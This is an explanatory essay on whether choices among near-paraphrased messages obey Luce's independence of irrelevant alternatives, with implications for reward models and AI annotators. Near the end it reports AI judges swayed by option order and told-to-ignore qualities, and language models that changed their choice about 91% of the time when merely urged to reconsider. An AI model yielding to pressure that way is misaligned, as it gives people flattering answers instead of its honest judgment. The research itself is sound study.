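A defender of IIA can say that "cat" and "feline" are one option worded twice. People guessing someone's favourite pet are choosing between animals, so the relevant odds are between animals, and adding "feline" doesn't change them. Similarly, a transport planner doesn't count each seat on a bus as a separate way to travel. Software designers sometimes group messages this way, as Google did for Smart Reply, which suggests short email replies. On this view, we should merge equivalent messages before asking whether IIA holds.

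### Merging works for exact synonyms

If people have fixed tastes and everyone is indifferent between "cat" and "feline", counting the two words as one message restores IIA. Together they get half the choices, as "cat" did alone, so the odds between the two animals stay at 1.

*The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023) formalizes this idea with axioms for a version of Luce's model that treats some options as replicas and avoids the red-bus/blue-bus problem. As Kovach and Tserenjigmid describe the model, each group of replicas has a fixed strength no matter how many of them are on the menu, and the replicas split the group's share evenly. If the dog and cat groups are equally strong, the shares match those of the two-group model.

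But merging equivalent messages doesn't restore IIA between the messages themselves. That requires the pair shift to be zero, while IIA between meanings requires the pooled shift to be zero, and they can't both be zero if anyone picks "feline". If people chose each of the three words a third of the time, merging would create a violation.

Someone who defends IIA by counting equivalent messages as one is therefore making a different claim about behaviour, which needs its own evidence. That claim can also fail, as it did when the choices of Ann, Ben and Carol violated IIA even though the soup, chicken and pizza answers all mean different things.

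### Chains of small rewordings

Exact synonyms are rare in longer texts, so a useful merging rule has to tolerate small differences. Consider five answers to someone who describes a symptom:

1. You should see a doctor about that.
2. It would be sensible to see a doctor about that.
3. You might want to see a doctor about that.
4. You could see a doctor about that if you're worried.
5. You only need to see a doctor about that if you're worried.

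In a list of answers, each can be close to the next while the first and last give different advice. Anyone who prefers one of those two to the other can't be exactly indifferent between neighbours at every step. A rule that merges all close neighbours puts the whole list in one group. If the rule stops partway, it counts two neighbours as separate options, though they may differ no more than the neighbours it merged.

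The defender can reply that a vague boundary is still a boundary. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but there are heaps, and "cat" and "feline" can be equivalent even if other cases are unclear. That's a good reply as far as it goes. But if equivalence is a matter of degree, substitution probably is too, and a rule that counts every message as either new or a copy can't represent that. (Nested logit can, through λ.)

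### Different messages with the same supporters

"Cat" and "kitten" appeal to many of the same people, but they aren't synonyms, and someone buying a pet would care which they got. Suppose "dog" ties with each of them in pairs, but when all three are offered, 50% of people choose "dog", 30% "cat" and 20% "kitten". Adding "kitten" then raises the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 1 to 1.67, which violates IIA. Merging synonyms doesn't remove this violation, because "cat" and "kitten" would still count as separate messages.

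We could also merge "cat" and "kitten", but then we would be grouping messages by shared support instead of shared meaning. By that criterion, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton would count as one option in the 2008 polls. We would also lose information about which message in a group people prefer. A reward model that gave every message in a group the same score couldn't rank "cat" above its misspelling "cta", although 95% of people in the earlier example did.

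Similar options may also affect each other in ways that no grouping captures. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) argues that choices can show further context effects when items are comparable but not exact replicas. If so, adding a second version of an answer might change how people see the first, as well as drawing away some people who would have chosen it.

### Equivalent to whom?

Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so a pharmacist would treat "take paracetamol" and "take acetaminophen" as the same advice, but many people know only one of the names. Suppose 40 out of 100 people prefer ibuprofen for a headache and 60 prefer paracetamol. Of those 60, 30 don't recognize "acetaminophen" and would rather take ibuprofen than an unfamiliar drug. The other 30 are indifferent between the two names and split evenly between them.

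| Menu | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol | Acetaminophen | Odds of ibuprofen over the other drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, paracetamol | 40 | 60 | not on the menu | 0.67 |
| Ibuprofen, acetaminophen | 70 | not on the menu | 30 | 2.33 |
| All three | 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.67 |

Every menu offers the same two drugs, but the odds of choosing one over the other depend on the wording. Merging messages by meaning therefore doesn't restore IIA here, even though the two names are perfect synonyms in a medical dictionary. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming each person is indifferent between any two messages of the same type. This assumption keeps their example simple, but the merging objection also relies on it.

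### Reading the groups off people's choices

Instead of deciding in advance which messages are equivalent, we could let people's choices decide. Kovach and Tserenjigmid call two options "revealed categorically similar" if the odds between them are the same on every menu that contains both. The procedure has three steps:

1. Offer every menu to enough people to estimate the shares.
2. For each pair of messages, calculate the odds on every menu that contains both.
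3. Put the two messages in the same group if those odds never change.

Suppose people choose among "dog", "cat", "feline" and "goldfish" as in the nested logit model, with equal strengths and λ = 0.5 for the two cat words. The table gives the odds for some menus.

| Pair | Alone | With "dog", "cat" and "feline" on the menu | With all four on the menu | Same group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" over "feline" | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
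| "Dog" over "cat" | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | no |
| "Dog" over "feline" | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | no |
| "Dog" over "goldfish" | 1 | no comparison | 1 | yes |

The procedure finds the cat group without a dictionary, but it also groups "dog" with "goldfish". Neither has a near-copy on any menu, so no other message changes how often one is chosen relative to the other. Kovach and Tserenjigmid say that nests like these should count as one nest. Adding "hound" would separate "dog" from "goldfish", because it would reduce the share of people choosing "dog" by a larger proportion. The groups therefore depend on which other messages are available.

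Options in the same group needn't be equally good. Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out that a commuter may regard all buses as similar and still prefer some of them, perhaps because their routes are faster. Revealed similarity is therefore a weaker condition than the equivalence the merging objection requires.

The model can also fail to describe the original example. Suppose again that half the population are cat lovers, of whom four in five prefer "cat" to "feline", and that dog lovers pick at random when "dog" isn't available. With only the two cat words on offer, "cat" beats "feline" by 65 to 35, or odds of 1.86. When "dog" is added, the dog lovers choose it and the odds rise to 4. The odds of "dog" over each cat word change too, so no two of the three words are revealed similar. Kovach and Tserenjigmid note that their model requires at least one pair out of any three options to keep the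 same odds whether or not the third is offered, so it can't describe this population.

Under Kovach and Tserenjigmid's main axiom, if a is similar to b and b is similar to c, then a is similar to c, so there can be no chain of similar options whose ends are dissimilar. They accept that more general notions of similarity may lack this property, but they consider it reasonable for theirs because their definition requires the odds between two similar options to stay fixed on every menu.

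Odds estimated from real choices always vary a little, so the researchers also propose a version with a tolerance. For each pair, they average the squared differences in log-odds between menus and call the pair similar if the average is below a threshold. They try different thresholds, keep those that sort the options into consistent groups, and select the grouping with the smallest violations of IIA within and between groups. With seven options, this leaves at most seven groupings to compare instead of 877.

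In simulations with six options in two groups of three, the full search recovered the groups in every trial when the errors in the shares were small, and in 391 of 400 trials when they were largest. However, the method is guaranteed to work only if the number of choices from every menu grows large. Six messages form 57 menus of two or more, and ten form 1,013. Ordinary preference data don't contain many choices from every menu, since annotators often see newly written messages that never appear again.

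The test can also be circular. If we define groups by the fact that IIA holds inside them, finding that it holds there is not evidence for IIA. We have to define the groups using some menus and then check whether they predict the odds on others.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists handle copies with a condition called independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the set contains a winner, or whether any candidate outside it wins.

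Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters, in which A1 and A2 are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, B wins with four. Without A2, A1 has five first places and wins, so this rule isn't independent of clones. The single transferable vote, which is independent of clones, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. A2 is eliminated first, both of its votes go to A1, and A1 wins, just as it would have without A2.

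Independence of clones concerns how a voting rule responds to a fixed set of voters' rankings, so it is a property of a method for combining preferences. IIA in Luce's sense is a property of people's choices. The two are connected because someone with fixed tastes who picks one message from a menu is in effect casting a first-place vote. Full substitution then violates IIA, and a duplicate can make the most popular message lose its lead. If people's choices satisfied IIA, a duplicate could never reverse the order of the existing messages.

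A better voting rule doesn't make people's choices satisfy IIA, but it can limit the harm when they don't. It may still choose the wrong clone. In an example with 12 voters, nine prefer A2 to its clone A1, but the single transferable vote elects A1. For messages, that would mean picking the right content in the worse wording.

The guarantees also do not extend to near-copies. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) studied candidates whom most voters, but not all, rank next to each other. With four or more candidates, none of the rules known to be independent of exact clones is independent of approximate clones in general. In data from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure skating, however, the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the result.

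### Why the standard fit follows average win rates

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, the paper by Procaccia and colleagues with the "Describe Paris" study, applies Tideman's idea to reward models. It starts from an equation for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Raising a message's score raises its predicted win rate against every other message. This improves the fit as long as the message wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and worsens it after that. Developers also add a small penalty for scores far from zero, so that the best fit always exists. If every pair counts equally, the best scores satisfy, for each message,

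observed average win rate = predicted average win rate + (a positive constant × score).

The right-hand side increases with the message's own score and has the same form for every message, so the scores rank messages by average win rate.

Average win rates amount to a Borda count, in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it. The Borda count isn't independent of clones, because adding a copy of a weak candidate gives extra points to those ranked above it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses this connection to propose robustness to near-copies as a natural first benchmark for reward learning.

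### Giving near-copies less weight

A developer can combine the data for exact copies before fitting the model, as the merging objection suggests. Procaccia and colleagues say that no such preprocessing can make the standard fit robust to near-copies, so they change how the model is fitted. They represent each answer as a point on a map of possible answers and assign every location to the nearest answer in the data. An answer's weight is its share of the map, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

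One of their examples places answers at three corners of a square map, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third answer changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy together have 0.42, with 0.025 for the original and 0.395 for the copy. This very uneven split matters little because the two have nearly the same results against the other answers.

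The scores now follow weighted average win rates. In the earlier example with soup, chicken and pizza, each dish could have a third of the weight, with the two pizza answers sharing theirs. These averages differ slightly from the earlier ones because they count each answer's comparison with itself as 50%, as the paper's definition does.

| Answer | One pizza answer | Two pizza answers, standard fit | Two pizza answers, weighted fit |
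|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 53.3% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Chicken | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Pizza (each) | 46.7% | 47.5% | 46.7% |

The main theorem also covers near-copies. It assumes that each annotator's scores change gradually across the map and that the win rates in the data match those in the population. Then, for any change in score the developer will tolerate, there is a distance from the original within which adding a copy changes no existing score by more than that amount. The copy's score is also within that amount of the original's. Procaccia and colleagues note that Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed a different weighting scheme in 2025.

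### The Paris case study in detail

The GPT-4o-mini annotators' preferences followed the same pattern as those of the people choosing dinner. The researchers instructed 40% of the annotators to rank romance first, then art, then food; 30% to rank food first, then romance, then art; and the rest to rank art first, then food, then romance. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons between newly written descriptions. To create near-copies, the researchers added a fourth topic, restaurants, which overlaps with food.

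Art does well against food with these annotators, just as chicken does against pizza. That would explain why the extra food-like descriptions moved art ahead of romance under the standard fit. Under the weighted fit, the average scores were roughly the same on both datasets. The results are averages over 20 training runs, so the difference is unlikely to come from one unusual run.

The study is more realistic than the theorem in that each description appeared in only one comparison. But the map is hard to justify. The researchers turned each description into a list of up to 1,500 numbers and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in a cube with one dimension for each number in the list. Most of those points probably don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris, and the researchers acknowledge that the cube may include many unreasonable answers. When they repeated the analysis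 with a region closer to the actual descriptions, romance came first on both datasets.

### What the weighted fit takes for granted

The map must place two messages close together only when every annotator values them similarly. "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" share most of their words but give opposite advice, so the map should not put them side by side. The paracetamol example poses the reverse problem. The two names differ in wording but refer to the same drug, so the map might place them close together even though half of the drug's supporters recognize only one of them.

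The map also affects which message wins. If pizza answers covered half of the map, and soup and chicken a quarter each, chicken would have the highest weighted average, at 55% against 50% for soup. Adding more pizza answers wouldn't change that, but the result would reflect the size of the pizza region as well as people's tastes. Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted fit as an approximation to the standard fit on every possible answer, so the result depends on which answers count as possible.

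No weighting can recover how strongly people feel, either. Procaccia and colleagues prove that two populations can produce identical pairwise data while their average scores differ by any amount. For example, b beats a two times in three if everyone mildly prefers b, but also if half the people almost always choose b and the other half choose a two times in three.

Finally, the theory assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model. "Adding a copy" means adding comparisons to the dataset, and annotators still see only two messages at a time. The pairwise votes would be the same whether adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" left "dog" with half of the choices or a third, so the weighted fit would give each message the same score in both cases.

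## What has been observed when people and AI models choose among similar messages

The models above allow anything from dilution to full substitution, so only observed choices can show how much of a duplicate's share comes from the message it copies. Most of the evidence about people is indirect. The most direct evidence comes from software that suggests replies to emails and chat messages, because it shows many people a short list of replies and records which one they pick.

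### Suggested replies in email and chat

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google system that offered three short replies under an email and let the user send any of them with one tap. It helped with 10% of replies sent from phones in Inbox, a Gmail app. A neural network scored each reply on a prepared list by how likely someone was to write it in answer to that email. The highest-scoring replies were often rewordings of each other. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", all ten top replies were acceptances, such as "Sure, I'll be there." and "Yeah, I'll be there."

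The engineers added two rules to make the menu more varied. One allowed only one reply from each intent, a group of replies with the same purpose. The other usually put a refusal in third place if the menu would otherwise have an acceptance but no refusal. When they switched both rules off, the click rate fell by about 7.5% relative to its usual level. If the usual rate were 10%, it would have dropped to about 9.25%.

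Full substitution between similar replies would explain the fall. Suppose 100 people would tap a suitable reply to the meeting invitation, 80 of them to accept and 20 to decline. If all three replies offered are acceptances, only the 80 will tap one. Replacing one acceptance with a refusal adds the other 20 without losing any of the 80, who still have two acceptances to choose from.

The increase in clicks that Google saw when it varied the menu is harder to reconcile with the logit model. Let w be the combined weight of typing a reply and of not replying, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of the three suggestions' scores. The click rate is then S/(S + w). If the network's scores rank replies by their appeal to users, the three highest-scoring replies give the largest possible S, so varying the menu should reduce clicks.

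But the network predicted what people would write, which may differ from what they would tap. Kannan and colleagues suggest that people who decline may prefer less direct wording, so the network would give blunt refusals low scores. If users like a ready-made refusal more than its score implies, the varied menu can have the larger S, which would be consistent with the logit model.

There are other reasons the experiment doesn't test IIA. It switched off both rules together, so the 7.5% combines the effect of adding duplicates with the effect of losing a refusal. Users could also type their own reply, which may account for some of the lost clicks. Most importantly, Kannan and colleagues report one click rate for the whole menu, while IIA concerns the odds of choosing one particular reply over another. To test it, we would need to know how often people chose a particular acceptance over a particular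 refusal, with and without a second acceptance on the menu.

Duplicates seem to have had some value. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, which usually held the reply added for variety. If everyone who tapped the third reply had found nothing suitable on a menu without the added variety, clicks would have fallen by about 20%. The actual drop was smaller, perhaps because some of these people settled for another reply or liked one of the rewordings, or because the rules left many menus unchanged.

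The system produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day from 376 intents, or about 34 wordings per intent. This supports the claim by Xu and colleagues that messages usually have near-equivalents, at least for short replies. But sharing an intent isn't a strict test of equivalence. The final menu for the meeting still had two acceptances, "Sure, I'll be there." and "Yes, I can.", because the system had put them in different groups.

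*Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) reports a live comparison of an old and a new system for suggesting replies on Skype. Both systems showed three replies and removed those that differed only in punctuation, contractions or simple synonyms. The new system was also designed to cover more of what a person might want to say. In a separate evaluation, human judges found at least two similar replies in 31.7% of the old system's sets of three and 19.9% of the new system's. The rate of unsuitable replies barely changed, from 7.8% to 8.0%.

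For two weeks, 10% of users got the new system, with these results:

| Clicks on | Change with more varied replies | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply | +4.7% | 0.0003 |
| First reply | +1.0% | 0.56 |
| Second reply | +10.3% | 0.0001 |
| Third reply | +6.7% | 0.019 |

The second row doesn't contradict IIA. Under IIA, more attractive second and third replies take share from the first reply, but also from not clicking, which is by far the largest option if few people click. If people clicked a suggestion for one message in ten and the first reply stayed the same, IIA would predict that the first reply would lose only about 0.5% of its clicks. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the experiment couldn't have detected such a small loss.

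Like Google's result, the Skype result suggests that people get less from a menu of similar replies. It also has the same main limitation, because the new system offered different replies as well as fewer duplicates, and Deb and colleagues don't report the odds of people choosing one fixed reply over another.

### Clicks, songs and restaurants

Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, tested IIA directly in several sets of choice data. They checked whether certain quantities have the same distribution on different menus, as IIA requires. For example, among people who click on either of two types of restaurant, the split between the two shouldn't depend on which other types the search page shows.

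*When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice* (Tomkins, 2017), a set of slides that covers this work, answers the question of whether independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds with "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". The applications were restaurant clicks, music and transport, so claims about IIA in choices between text messages need evidence from text.

These data provide little evidence about choices among paraphrases. In the restaurant data, the options are types of Japanese restaurant that appear in search results. In the music data, the researchers treated the last three genres a listener had played as a menu, though the listener never saw one, and counted the next genre as the choice if it was one of those three.

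Web data can also make IIA appear to fail when it doesn't. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) point out that the options people see often depend on their preferences, as when an online shop recommends products. Suppose 100 dog lovers and 100 cat lovers use a website that asks them to choose between "dog" and "cat", and they always pick their favourite animal. The website also offers "goldfish" to 20 of the dog lovers and 80 of the cat lovers, but nobody picks it. "Dog" gets 80% of the choices among people who weren't offered "goldfish" and 20% among those who were, even though the extra option changed nobody's choice.

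| Menu | Choose "dog" | Choose "cat" | Odds of dog over cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Dog, cat, goldfish | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

The odds differ by a factor of 16 because the two menus went to different people, although "goldfish" changed nobody's choice. Suggested replies have the same problem because they depend on the email or chat message being answered. Someone who sees three acceptances has probably received a different kind of message from someone who sees two acceptances and a refusal, so click logs can't replace an experiment that assigns menus at random.

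### Identical options, long lists and decoys

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered people four identical pairs of stockings, rather than messages. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences in quality that didn't exist.

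So exact duplicates may split their combined share unevenly, unlike "cat" and "feline" in the two-group model. IIA can still fail when the split is uneven, as the pet example showed, but position can distort a test of it. If "feline" always comes last and people with weak preferences favour the last option, "feline" will take choosers from "dog" as well as "cat". That would look like dilution, though it has nothing to do with what the words mean.

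A related habit, which psychologists call partition dependence, favours dilution more directly. It is the tendency to spread money or probability evenly over whatever categories a list contains, so splitting one category into two raises its combined total. Someone who chose among the three pet words this way would pick each a third of the time, as the equal-score logit model predicts.

It isn't clear how far the habit of spreading choices evenly extends to picking a single message. A person dividing money among three funds can hedge by putting some in each, which isn't possible when sending one reply. The data on suggested replies are also evidence against people spreading their clicks evenly over the list regardless of content. If they did, a menu of three acceptances would get as many clicks as a varied one, but it appeared to get fewer in both experiments. The differences were only 5%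 to 8%, so a milder tendency could still exist.

Two other effects could push the odds away from IIA in a different direction from substitution. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not clearly worse than the other, makes the first option more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle choice. The classic experiments used consumer products. If the attraction effect carries over to wording, adding the misspelling "cta" might make "cat" more attractive relative to "dog". The pair shift for "dog" over "cat" would then be negative, whereas substitution makes it positive.

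None of these studies gave people a fixed menu of messages, added a paraphrase of one of them and compared the odds. Rajput and colleagues did this with an AI model and left a comparison with people on the same menus to future work. The evidence about people therefore supports the direction of the effect in the pet argument but doesn't measure its size.

### How firmly annotators hold their choices

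A direct test would also need choices that reflect what people prefer. Wu recruited 50 people online to do the usual annotation task of selecting the better of two chatbot responses. Each person judged 20 pairs. After four of these, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, labelled it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better.

Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a response that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

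Psychologists call this choice blindness. It shows that an annotator's explanation is poor evidence of why they chose a response, but it doesn't show that the choice was random. Someone can prefer one response while reading both and then forget which was which. Some participants who hadn't reported the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or afterwards. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the response wasn't the one they had selected, so the undetected swaps include any that participants noticed but didn't mention.

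A result from the same experiment that matters more for IIA is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers who created the dataset had agreed with their annotators 63% of the time. If careful readers would also reach 63%, about half of the participants' choices would have to be guesses to explain the lower figure. Random guesses satisfy IIA, so they make substitution between similar messages harder to detect. If half of choosers guessed, the share of "dog" would fall from 50% to about 42% when "feline" joined the menu, even if everyone else who chose "dog" still chose it.

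That calculation is rough because the pairs and the people differed, and because differences in taste also reduce agreement. People also have clearer views about dogs and cats than about two similar explanations of a nickname. Still, a study that uses typical chatbot responses could find something close to dilution simply because many annotators barely care which response wins.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators' answers can reflect stable preferences, preferences made up on the spot, or no preference. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that an annotator who picks one response in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They are more worried about answers that depend on the wording of the question or the order of the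 options.

Unlike random guessing, responding to order or wording can violate IIA whether or not the menu contains duplicates. A violation therefore may not be evidence of substitution, so we need to check whether it is larger when the added message is a paraphrase.

### A paraphrase on an AI model's menu

Rajput and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 with Jev, an online service that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and froze their materials and analysis code before the first measurement. The main tasks were to choose which of several short, plainly worded labels best described a customer's request, such as a question to a bank.

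For each request, the researchers took the right label and the wrong label that Jev rated most plausible, then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The main analysis covers the 547 requests for which Jev gave both original labels a probability of at least 5% in a preliminary run. The table compares the average probabilities with those that dilution and full substitution would imply if the paraphrase were as strong as the original wrong label.

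| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | not on the menu |
| After, under dilution | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| After, under full substitution | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| After, as measured | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right label kept nearly all of its probability. The average pair shift was +0.365 and the average pooled shift was −0.110, with confidence intervals that excluded both pure dilution and full substitution. Rajput and colleagues report that the pair shift was 53% of the way from dilution to full substitution and the pooled shift was 84% of the way.

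The two percentages differ because the ln 2 benchmarks assume that the paraphrase is as popular as the original, and here it was only about half as popular. We can correct for this using the pair shift minus the pooled shift, 0.475, which measures how the wrong label's support divided between the two wordings. Given that division, dilution implies a pair shift of 0 and a pooled shift of −0.475, while full substitution implies a pair shift of +0.475 and a pooled shift of 0. Against these corrected benchmarks, both measured shifts are 77% of the way from dilution to full substitution.

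In the nested logit model, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.23, compared with about 0.73 for votes between versions of one model in Chatbot Arena. Jev therefore treats a paraphrase much more like a duplicate than those votes would suggest. But the two wordings aren't interchangeable, since Jev usually gives one of them more probability. The paraphrase scored higher than the original in a quarter of cases.

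The pair shift also varied with order. It was +0.36 when the paraphrase came last and +0.57 when it came first, so part of the apparent substitution depends on where the paraphrase appears in the list.

The study also added options that weren't paraphrases. Adding a label that resembled the wrong one raised the odds of choosing the right label over the wrong one by about 10%. This is weak substitution, the opposite of an attraction effect, which would have helped the wrong label. Adding a label that resembled the right one had no detectable average effect when the added label came last.

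Adding an unrelated news topic typically changed the odds between the two original labels by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation between identical calls, even though Jev gave the topic at most 0.1% of the probability. Neither dilution nor substitution can explain this, because the topic took almost no probability from the other options. Longer lists made the changes larger. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, the odds typically changed by a factor of almost three.

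### Why different AI systems give different answers

A language model that picks an option by writing its label applies the logit formula to its scores for every possible next piece of text, so IIA holds automatically for one fixed prompt. But adding an option changes the prompt, so the model recomputes all the scores. Whether IIA holds across menus depends on how much the scores change.

Rajput and colleagues ran the paraphrase test on two other AI systems for comparison:

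| System | How it scores the options | Pair shift | Pooled shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Each option separately | +0.005 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | With the whole list in the prompt | −0.01 | −0.43 |
| Jev | Probably with the options affecting one another | +0.37 | −0.11 |

Kev-4B comes close to dilution because an option's score doesn't depend on the rest of the list. Reward models score options in much the same way. Kev-4B's pooled shift is smaller than ln 2 (about 0.69), as we would expect if the paraphrases were on average about three quarters as strong as the originals.

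The Qwen model also has an average pair shift near zero, but it doesn't satisfy IIA. Adding one option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three, but these changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. A test of IIA that reports only an average shift across many prompts could miss such large violations.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether replacing one of three responses changes how an AI judge ranks the other two. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 ranked responses A, B and C to a prompt, and then A, B and D. With C or D in last place, the smaller model reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases and the larger one in 7.1%. With C or D in first place, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

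These reversals show that an AI judge's rankings can be unstable, but they don't measure violations of IIA in Luce's sense. A judge that independently puts A above B in 95% of attempts will rank them in opposite orders in 9.5% of pairs of attempts, even if the odds never change. To distinguish this randomness from a violation of IIA, we would need to know how often the judge reversed A and B when it saw the same menu twice. The researchers also didn't choose C and D to resemble A or B, so the test doesn't show how paraphrases in particular affect rankings.

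In a test closer to the case of near-equivalent messages, Tripathi and colleagues created pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone. Four AI judges, told to consider only the formatting, declared a tie in 2% to 7% of pairs. When the same judges scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. Comparing the responses side by side therefore led the judges to pick a winner, often because of qualities they had been told to ignore.

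In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve language models on choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a level of risk, and the model answered with a single letter. To test IIA, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. Nobody has a good reason to choose it, so adding it should not affect the choice between the other two.

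They measured the result with an index that equals 1 if the log-odds between the two original portfolios stay the same and falls towards 0 as the change grows:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|change in log-odds|)).

The averages ranged from 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. For a single comparison, those values would mean the odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 15, respectively. Yet all twelve models reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and most ranked portfolios consistently. So a model can rank options consistently even when the strength of its preferences depends heavily on which options it is offered.

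Buchanan and Foster also offered each model a choice between two identical portfolios. Nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one of the two letters. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had a weaker position bias, with a split of about 80:20 between the outer pairs of stockings. The models with the strongest position bias tended to have the largest violations of IIA, which suggests that many of these violations come from how the list is laid out. All the models tested, including GPT-4o from 2024, answered without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they choose.

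### Why AI annotators can't stand in for people

Jev, Kev-4B and the Qwen model gave three different results on the same menus. If we used Kev-4B to represent people, we would conclude that human preferences over text satisfy IIA, but using Jev would lead us to the opposite conclusion. The result of an AI test of IIA therefore depends on how the chosen system computes its scores, and we have no independent reason to think that any of these systems computes them as people do.

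Jev's task also has a right answer. If a bank customer has lost a card, the probability that "lost card" is the right label shouldn't fall because the list contains two wordings of a wrong label. Full substitution is therefore sound reasoning about probability here, but people may not respond to paraphrases the same way when they choose what they like.

The argument about pets depends on divided tastes, and a single model isn't a population. Its answers to a repeated question vary because the software samples them at random, not because some copies love dogs and others love cats. The Oppenheimer experiment used GPT-4 as its only annotator, so it could show at most how GPT-4 chooses. Researchers can tell a model to play dog lovers and cat lovers in fixed proportions, but doing so assumes the divided tastes instead of providing evidence for them.

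People and models also make different mistakes. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred a response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, whereas the human participants failed to report 91% of swaps. The tasks weren't identical, and the models had the advantage that their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When those answers contained only a letter and no reasons, the share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead reported the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

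When a developer uses AI models as annotators, the models' choices are the preference data, so those models are the right subjects to study. The developer can cheaply show the same model a menu with and without a paraphrase, in every order and many times over. The whole Jev study, with almost 300,000 calls, cost about seven dollars.

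## How to test the claim with choices among three or more messages

Researchers can test the claim directly by showing some people two messages, showing others the same two plus a paraphrase of one, and comparing the two groups' odds of choosing one original message over the other. Most of the design of Rajput and colleagues' study of Jev carries over to people.

### The menus

Suppose the question is again "What should I cook tonight?", and that answers recommending soup and roast chicken tied in a pilot study. Each participant sees one of three menus, picked at random:

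- soup and chicken
- soup, chicken and a reworded version of the chicken answer
- soup, chicken and pizza

Participants must pick one answer, and every order of the answers appears equally often. Nobody answers the same question twice, because someone who has already chosen between soup and chicken may repeat that choice. Participants can answer many different questions, with a new random menu each time.

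The table shows the odds of soup over chicken that each account predicts if people like both chicken answers equally and pizza appeals equally to supporters of soup and supporters of chicken.

| Account | Soup, chicken | With reworded chicken | With pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA (dilution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full substitution | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial substitution (λ = 0.5) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Any third answer helps soup | 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
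| The rewording makes the original look better | 1 | below 1 | 1 |

The pizza menu shows whether a shift comes from the paraphrase or from adding any third answer. A fair share of people must choose pizza, since an answer that nobody picks can't take choices from the others. Pizza might also appeal mostly to people who like chicken, so the experiment should use several unrelated dishes.

These three menus can miss a violation if everyone who wants chicken picks the original wording, as in the earlier example where every cat lover picked "cat". A fourth menu, with only soup and the reworded chicken answer, solves this. Let o and o′ be the odds of the two chicken answers over soup on the menus of two. IIA then predicts that soup's share on the menu of three will be

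1 / (1 + o + o′),

which is a third if both chicken answers tie with soup. This prediction doesn't depend on how chicken's supporters divide between the two wordings.

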